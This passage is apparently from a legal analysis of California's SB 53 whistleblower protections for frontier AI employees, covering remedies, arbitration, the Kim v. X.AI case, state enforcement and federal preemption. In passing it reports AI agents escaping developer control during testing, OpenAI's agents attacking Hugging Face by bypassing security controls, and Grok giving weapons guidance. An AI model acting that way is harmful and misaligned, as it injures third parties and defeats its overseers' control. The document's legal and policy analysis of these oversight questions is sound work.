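An appeal doesn't suspend the order, although in California an appeal generally suspends an injunction that compels a party to change the existing situation. An order to reinstate a dismissed employee is likely to be such an injunction, so without this exception a company could appeal and keep the engineer out of work for another year or two.

The order lasts until a court or the Labor Commissioner decides the matter, unless the judge sets another date. Meanwhile, the company may still discipline or fire her for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". If she speaks to a journalist about the skipped review after getting her job back, she and the company will disagree about whether that conduct is unrelated to her claim.

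Employees who sue under Section 1102.5 already had nearly the same right to ask for an injunction, as the text in LegalFix's *Section 1102.62* shows. So a communications manager whose company fires her for reporting a broken framework can also ask for one, although she isn't a covered employee.

### Attorney's fees

Section 1107.1(f) authorizes, but does not require, a court to make the company pay the reasonable legal fees of an employee who wins. The section gives a winning company no matching right to recover its fees from the employee.

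Attorney's fees may matter more in AI than elsewhere. A good safety researcher can often find another well-paid job within months, so her lost salary may come to less than the cost of a trial, and few lawyers would take the case for a share of it. Smith writes of whistleblower cases generally that the right to fees, which the Legislature added to Section 1102.5 from 2021, made many good claims worth pursuing. Critics had objected that the change would encourage employees to sue instead of settling, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide written for employers.

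### What the act leaves out

SB 53 doesn't mention damages, a penalty for retaliation, arbitration or the loss of shares. An employee's legal position on damages and penalties depends partly on what she reported.

| | Danger report only | Violation report |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage test in court | Yes | Yes |
| Two-stage test before the Labor Commissioner | Unclear | Yes |
| 90-day presumption | Probably not | Yes |
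| Temporary injunction | Yes | Yes |
| Attorney's fees | Yes, at the judge's discretion | Yes, at the judge's discretion |
| Damages | Probably | Yes |
| Penalty of up to $10,000 | Probably not | Yes |

#### Damages

The Institute for Law & AI assumes that an employee who sues for retaliation is entitled to damages for losses such as missed pay. A company could argue that she isn't, because the Legislature listed injunctions and attorney's fees as remedies in SB 53, but not damages.

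Like SB 53's whistleblower provisions, Section 1102.5 doesn't mention damages, yet employers who violate it have to pay them. Section 1105 helps explain why, because it preserves an injured employee's right to damages for violations of "this chapter", meaning Chapter 5. SB 53's provisions are in Chapter 5.1, which has no equivalent section.

The employee still has the better argument on damages. California's Civil Code has a general rule that a person harmed by another's unlawful act can recover damages. The two-stage test also fits a claim for damages, since it depends on what the company would have done if the employee had not reported. It would be strange to create that test for a lawsuit in which she could win only a court order and attorney's fees. Courts must also read the act liberally.

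She can also avoid the problem if the company fired her. California courts allow a separate claim for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, which can bring damages for lost earnings and distress, and punitive damages in bad cases. SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under other state laws. But this claim is mainly for people who have lost their jobs. If a company moves a biosecurity tester to a dull job on the billing system because she reported a danger, she would need damages under SB 53 itself.

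#### The $10,000 penalty

According to the text on FindLaw, Section 1102.5(f) makes an employer liable for a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee "for each violation of this section". The money goes to the employee. The Institute for Law & AI treats the penalty as available under SB 53 and calls it meagre.

The penalty is meagre, and it probably doesn't apply to every case, because it covers violations of "this section", meaning Section 1102.5. If a company punishes an employee for reporting a violation, it breaks Section 1102.5 as well as SB 53, so she can claim the penalty. If it punishes her for reporting a lawful danger, it breaks only SB 53's Section 1107.1. SB 53 makes its remedies cumulative with "remedies or penalties available under all other laws", but that preserves existing penalties without extending them to new violations. The Labor Code's fallback penalty, for provisions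 that have none of their own, is generally $100 per employee for each pay period.

Neither amount would worry a large frontier developer. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 roughly every ten minutes. The Transparency chapter's much larger penalty, up to $1 million, covers violations such as missing documents and failures to follow a framework, but not retaliation. The threat to the company comes from the employee's lawsuit, so the uncertainty over damages matters more.

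#### Arbitration

Many employers have their staff sign agreements to settle disputes through private arbitration instead of in court. SB 53 doesn't exempt whistleblower claims from these agreements, and California probably couldn't have done so by itself. The state had already tried to stop employers from making arbitration a condition of employment. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked that law because it showed the "hostility towards arbitration" that the Federal Arbitration Act was meant to overcome.

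The same court has continued in that direction. Proskauer's *O’Dell v. Aya Healthcare Servs., Inc., 171 F.4th 1173 (9th Cir. 2026)* (2026) describes a case in which four arbitrators split evenly on whether a healthcare company's arbitration agreement was valid. A trial judge relied on the two rulings against the agreement and refused to enforce it against more than 250 other former employees. The Ninth Circuit reversed. The agreement also required an arbitrator to decide questions about its validity, so an AI employee who thinks her agreement is unfair may have to argue that in arbitration.

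Congress has exempted sexual harassment and assault claims from forced arbitration. The exemption helped eight engineers who say SpaceX fired them for raising concerns about harassment and discrimination. On 10 November 2026, an appeals court refused to send their case to arbitration (Brittain, 2026, *SpaceX must face sex-bias claims after appeals court rejects arbitration request*). The engineers didn't first have to prove that their harassment claims would survive a motion to dismiss (McKay, 2026, *SpaceX Loses Appeal to Force Sexual Harassment Lawsuit Into Private Arbitration*). SpaceX also owns xAI, but an xAI engineer who complained only about bioweapons could not use the exemption.

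Arbitration wouldn't remove all her rights. An arbitrator should apply the two-stage test because it is part of the law she is claiming under, although the company might argue that an arbitration isn't a "civil action". Under California procedure, she could also ask a court for a temporary order if the arbitrator's award might otherwise come too late to help. The agreement doesn't bind the Labor Commissioner, who never signed it, as a California appeal court concluded about retaliation complaints in *Crestwood Behavioral Health v. Lacy* (2021). An employee generally has one year to complain to the Commissioner.

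#### Shares

Equity is often the largest part of an AI researcher's pay, and William Saunders said employees who refused OpenAI's exit agreement faced losing theirs. SB 53 doesn't mention clawbacks, which are terms that let a company cancel or take back an employee's shares.

Two parts of Section 1107.1(a) could still apply. One bans contracts that "prevent" a covered employee from making a protected report. Losing $2 million for calling the Attorney General would stop most people, so a company would have a poor argument that a clawback prevents nothing because the employee is free to report and give up the shares. The other part bans retaliation, and taking an employee's shares because she made a report seems a clear example. If the company waits until she has left, though, it might argue that she is no longer a covered employee.

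Shares that haven't vested are harder to recover. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court decided that an employee who resigned before his restricted stock vested had not earned it as wages. A dismissed whistleblower can distinguish that case because she didn't choose to leave. But she would normally claim the shares as damages, so if she reported a danger, she faces the statute's gap on damages again. A private company can also hurt her even if she keeps her shares, by excluding her from the sales in which staff can cash them in.

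#### The next employer

Safety researchers often move between AI companies. Section 1102.5(d) forbids an employer to retaliate against someone for a report she made in a former job. SB 53 has no matching clause. It protects disclosures about "the frontier developer", which most naturally means the employee's current employer. If a researcher reports a danger at one company and her next employer fires her on learning of it, she may have no claim under either law unless her report also described a legal violation.

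### Kim v. X.AI Corp.

The closest public case comes from before SB 53. *Devin Kim vs. X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026), the complaint that Kim's lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026, gives his account in detail.

Kim joined xAI in April 2024 and was promoted that December. He says he then began complaining that the company spent too few resources on safety. In January 2025 he warned that Grok could give people usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed stronger tests for biological risk and training the model to refuse dangerous questions. His supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly responded to such concerns by saying "AI safety is useless".

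Kim was also working with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, to study whether Grok treated racial groups differently. On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Kim moved to the safety team full time that month. In August he sent xAI's legal department a report on discrimination in the model, and on Friday 12 September he briefed Elon Musk.

Ba fired him the following Monday, the same week he and Hendrycks planned to present their work. According to Kim, Ba said the safety project was "not working out". Hendrycks objected by phone and later told Kim that Ba kept changing his reasons.

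Kim makes five claims:

1. retaliation under Section 1102.5(b);
2. retaliation under Section 98.6;
3. wrongful termination in violation of public policy;
4. unfair competition;
5. breach of the duty of good faith in his employment contract, because xAI allegedly fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting.

He asks for compensatory and punitive damages and legal fees. He doesn't ask for his job back, and he doesn't mention the $10,000 penalty.

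Because Section 1102.5 requires a suspected breach of law, Kim has had to find laws that cover what he warned about. He cites a federal ban on distributing information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction, but it applies only when the distributor knows that the recipient intends to commit a violent crime. It is hard to say that a chatbot company knows this about an anonymous user. He also cites a California statute on government use of AI, which he quotes as stating that nobody "should" suffer discrimination from AI systems. That wording reads more like a policy than a prohibition. Finally, he cites consumer protection and unfair competition laws, arguing that xAI misled customers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased. These are probably his best choices, because a false claim about a product is an ordinary violation of law. He needs only reasonable cause to believe that xAI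 broke one of them.

Kim's allegations about why Ba fired him are strong. If the jury believes him about the timing and Ba's remarks, he should clear the first stage, and xAI would then need clear and convincing evidence of another reason. xAI's lawyers will probably attack Hendrycks as a witness. Reuters reported that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit Hendrycks co-founded, named Kim its president the week before Kim sued.

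xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. News reports since then have mentioned neither an answer in court nor a ruling.

#### The same facts a year later

xAI fired Kim two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. If every date were a year later, Kim would have been a covered employee from July 2026, when he joined the safety team and began collecting data on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. In January, when he led the research tools team, he probably wouldn't have been.

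SB 53 would protect only some of his warnings. The act covers dangers like biological weapons, but not racial bias in a chatbot or help with ordinary bombs. His last and most prominent reports were about bias. If the evidence showed that Ba fired him for those alone, he would have no claim under SB 53 and would have to rely on Section 1102.5. The contributing-factor test makes this less of a problem, since his warnings about biological weapons need only have played some part in the firing.

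It would also matter whom he told. Warnings to Ba and Musk would count because they had authority over him. A warning to Hendrycks might not count if Hendrycks was an outside adviser and not an employee. A fear that Grok could help someone make anthrax would probably be too general without a test result, though he might have had one from his work on the safety team.

Kim would gain more in the legal violations he could report. By 2026 xAI was probably a large frontier developer, so if its framework promised tests for biological risk and Ba skipped them, Kim could report that breach without relying on the federal explosives law.

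No publicly reported lawsuit has yet relied on Section 1107.1. A developer may still have retaliated against a covered employee since January, as an employee who signed an arbitration agreement may be pursuing her claim in private.

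## What the state can do with a report, and whether federal law may override SB 53

The engineer's lawsuit is about her job, and what happens to the model depends on the Attorney General, who received her letter in March 2027. SB 53 doesn't require the office to investigate the letter, answer it or tell her what it decides. Her company had to update her every month on her anonymous report, so she may learn less from the state than from her employer.

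### Who else may read the report

The Attorney General may forward a covered employee's report to other authorities, including the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. Forwarding can weaken the report's confidentiality, because a federal agency that holds a copy isn't bound by California's public records exemption and must follow the federal Freedom of Information Act. That act's exemptions will often cover trade secrets and personal details, but federal officials would decide whether they apply, and California couldn't overrule them.

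The exemption also doesn't govern lawsuits. If the state sues the company, the company's lawyers will ask for the evidence behind the claim, and a judge will decide how much of her letter they see. Only five people saw the pathogen results, so removing her name might not hide who wrote it.

### The yearly totals

Beginning on 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. OES must do the same for critical safety incidents. No official count of employee reports is public yet, so the Attorney General's first report should give some idea of whether anyone is using the law.

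The Attorney General's count of reports will probably be too low, because it only has to include those made by covered employees under the Whistleblower chapter. It can leave out a report that a communications manager makes under Section 1102.5 about a broken framework, and a covered employee's letter that the office hasn't reviewed yet.

The document may not contain much detail either. SB 53 covers only a handful of companies, so even a breakdown by type of danger could identify one company or person. The Attorney General must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality or a developer's trade secrets. The number of reports alone would still be useful. OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and zero reports for the same period would suggest that staff either don't know about the law or don't trust it.

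### When the company has broken the law

The engineer's company promised a pathogen review and skipped it, so the Attorney General can sue. Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large frontier developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a document that meets the law's requirements;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the law forbids;
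- fails to report an incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Only the state can sue for this penalty, and the engineer gets no share of it. The state can win even if her test results don't prove a danger, but the results bear on how severe the violation was, which is another reason to describe the violation and the results in the same letter.

The California Legislature didn't define "per violation", and the maximum penalty depends heavily on what it means. Suppose a company promises to monitor its test environments continuously and then lets the monitoring lapse for 100 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million if the lapse is one violation, but $100 million if each day counts separately. Only the larger penalty would worry a big company such as SpaceX, xAI's parent, which took in $1 million about every 28 minutes in 2025.

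Some duties in the Transparency chapter don't clearly carry a penalty. The list of penalized violations doesn't plainly include a company's failure to review its framework or to keep the full text of a document it redacted.

Section 22757.15 also doesn't mention court orders. The Attorney General could use it to fine the company for skipping the review, but not to make the company carry out the review or withdraw the model. That would require another law, most obviously California's unfair competition law, which allows injunctions against unlawful business practices. Breaking SB 53 looks like one. A company could argue that the Legislature chose limited enforcement and that prosecutors shouldn't get around it. But SB 53 restricts only who may recover its own penalty, and it expressly leaves existing remedies alone.

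The unfair competition law could also apply to frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold, which face no SB 53 penalty for lying about their safety tests.

### When there is only a danger

If instead the company had made no promises and broken no rules, and the engineer reported only that its model gives accurate pathogen instructions, the Institute for Law & AI concludes that nobody would have a clear power to act on the report. OES lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, the Attorney General has no clear mandate without a legal violation, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The Attorney General could call the company, warn the Governor or pass the report to federal officials, but none of these steps would oblige the company to withdraw the model.

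The Institute is right about SB 53 itself, but the state's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests another way to act on a danger report. The complaint relies partly on public nuisance law, which can apply to conduct that endangers a community even if no statute specifically forbids it. The California Attorney General's Office argues that people who depend on internet-connected computers shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from unsafe experiments. If the courts accept that careless testing can be a public nuisance, a danger report could supply the evidence for a claim.

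The engineer's case would be harder than the one against OpenAI, because OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company and her model hasn't hurt anyone yet. Courts can act against a threatened nuisance, but a judge would want strong evidence before taking a product off the market because of something a stranger might do with it.

### What the agencies have done so far

After the 2025 legislative session, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws, according to lawyers Hirst and Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. His office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. It subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta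 Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued in November.

The complaint accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's subpoenas by answering with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI may dispute this, but the complaint shows how an employee's report can help. Investigators who don't know what a company has on file must make general requests, which the company can answer vaguely. If an employee has listed the relevant documents by title and location, investigators can ask for them by name, and the company will find it harder to leave them out.

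The lawsuit's caption cites other laws, so the case isn't a straightforward test of SB 53. No penalty under the Transparency chapter has become public in the law's first eleven months.

OES has opened its reporting portal, but the Transparency chapter gives it mostly clerical work. The agency collects incident reports and risk summaries, reviews incidents, forwards reports and prepares yearly totals. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed how to triage incident information among the choices California had to make. Michael Chen, who co-wrote their report, has since joined OES.

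### Attempts to strengthen the law in 2026

In August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI became the first major lab to ask California to change SB 53, according to The Next Web. It made a fairly narrow request, that developers monitor during training and evaluation for serious incidents in which a model could "bypass a third party's security controls and compromise the third party's confidential information", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That description fits the attack on Hugging Face well but doesn't cover a model that helps somebody make a pathogen. OpenAI also wanted stronger protections against models that get around a developer's own security.

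In September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, added in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that developers should have to give prompt written notice to organisations whose systems their models break into. Lehane's essay doesn't mention whistleblowers, but a monitoring rule would help them a good deal, because any employee could then report an unmonitored test run as a violation, regardless of her job or what her company's framework promised.

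OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session. The Next Web reported doubts that the changes could pass in time, and evidently they didn't. Lehane's essay names four AI bills that had passed the Legislature by 9 September, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of DNA orders. In November the state was still recommending wider incident reporting as a future step. There is no sign that the session changed the Whistleblower chapter either, so it still excludes contractors and keeps the 50-casualty threshold.

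Newsom signed two of those bills. According to the Governor of California, SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Both could eventually make the state less dependent on insiders, but the state would still have to enact its November recommendations before every developer had to undergo independent testing.

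Those recommendations came from an order Newsom issued in September, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, as reported in LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). For whistleblowers, the most important proposal is the power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. An official could then act on a report of danger even if the company had broken no law, which no official can do now. A second proposal would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors without human input. None of the main proposals in the Governor's summary concerns whistleblowers directly.

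Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation that month, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### New York and Illinois

Two other states, New York and Illinois, have passed frontier AI laws modeled on SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Next Web describes the New York and Illinois laws as stronger than California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with the usual 15 days in California, and that penalties could reach $3 million for repeat violations.

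Employees in those states depend less on the AI laws, because both states' general whistleblower statutes already protect any employee who reports danger. New York's statute also covers independent contractors, so contract red-teamers there have protection that SB 53 does not provide.

California is better in other respects. A New York employee must usually try to tell her employer before she goes to a public body, while a Californian can go straight to the Attorney General. SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting process and monthly updates, which New York's general statute doesn't require.

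### Where SB 53 gives way to federal law

The Legislature wrote two limits into SB 53. First, the act doesn't apply to the extent that federal law preempts, or overrides, it. This limit adds little, because the US Constitution already makes valid federal law prevail over state law.

The second, more important limit is that a federal agency's contract with a frontier developer prevails if SB 53 "strictly conflicts" with it. Suppose the Defense Department hires a lab to build a classified model, and the contract forbids the lab's staff from revealing test results to anyone outside the federal government. A tester who sent those results to the California Attorney General might then have no protection under SB 53, because the company and the agency had in effect agreed to remove her right to it.

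The word "strictly" should keep this narrow. A contract that calls the work confidential, without ruling out reports that the law protects, doesn't strictly conflict with the law. The tester could also report to a federal authority, such as the department's inspector general, which the contract in this example allows. A separate federal law protects contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety connected with a federal contract.

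### The executive order

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aims to block states from regulating AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). A president can't cancel a state law by order, because that takes Congress or an agency using power Congress has given it. The order instead directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

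A federal lawsuit against SB 53 would be difficult. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI safety that SB 53 could conflict with, so the federal government would have to rely mostly on the Constitution. The best target would be the Transparency chapter, which compels companies to publish statements. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because that part probably violated the companies' right to free speech. California could answer that whether a company ran a pathogen test is a plain fact, not an opinion on a political controversy.

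The Whistleblower chapter compels much less speech than the Transparency chapter, and it regulates employment, which states have always done. If a court struck down the Transparency chapter, the Whistleblower chapter would still have a good chance of surviving, because SB 53 requires courts to keep whatever can work alone. The Whistleblower chapter defines catastrophic risk itself but relies on the Transparency chapter's definition of a frontier developer, so the court would have to leave that definition in place.

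No ruling against SB 53 has become public, and California was still putting the law into effect in November 2026.

### What Congress might do

Congress is the more serious threat because it can override state law directly. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An employee's report of such a risk would be natural evidence in court. But the bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

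Whether an employee would keep her rights in California depends on how Congress words that part of any bill, and the wording could affect the two kinds of report quite differently.

| What happens | Danger reports | Violation reports |
|---|---|---|
| A court strikes down only the Transparency chapter | Probably still protected | Section 1102.5 protects reports that a company broke other laws, but skipping a promised test is no longer a violation in itself |
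| Congress replaces state safety rules for AI developers but leaves employment law alone | Still protected | Section 1102.5 protects reports that a company broke the new federal rules |
| Congress overrides every state law written specifically for AI | Not protected, unless the federal law protects them | Section 1102.5 probably survives, because it covers every industry |
| A federal contract strictly conflicts with SB 53 | Not protected where the conflict exists | Section 1102.5 still applies, subject to federal secrecy law |

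Protection for violation reports is less vulnerable to a federal override because Section 1102.5 covers breaches of federal statutes as well as state ones. If Congress required frameworks and made companies follow them, Section 1102.5 would immediately cover any employee in California who reported a breach. Protection for danger reports exists only in a chapter that the Legislature wrote for AI companies, so it would be among the first protections lost under a broad override. New York's decision to rely on its general statute looks shrewd because a federal law aimed at state AI rules would probably leave that statute in place.

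OpenAI's approach carries a milder version of the same risk. Lehane wants states to adopt compatible rules that Congress can later turn into a national standard, which the company calls "reverse federalism". His list of what the national law should contain includes testing, cybersecurity, incident reporting and measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, but not whistleblower protection. If Congress copied the states' transparency rules into a federal law that replaced the state laws, it could drop the employee protections without anyone having argued against them.

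Congress could avoid this with one sentence. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the federal law on corporate fraud, provides that its whistleblower section doesn't reduce any employee's rights under federal or state law. A similar sentence in an AI bill, applied to the whole bill, would preserve both of California's whistleblower laws. Newsom has asked more broadly that Congress treat California's framework as a minimum standard.

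The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would make it less important whether federal law overrides SB 53, because the Act would give AI workers across the country a federal right to report dangers. Congress could also exempt such claims from forced arbitration, which California can't do. The bill will expire if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters will then have to reintroduce it.
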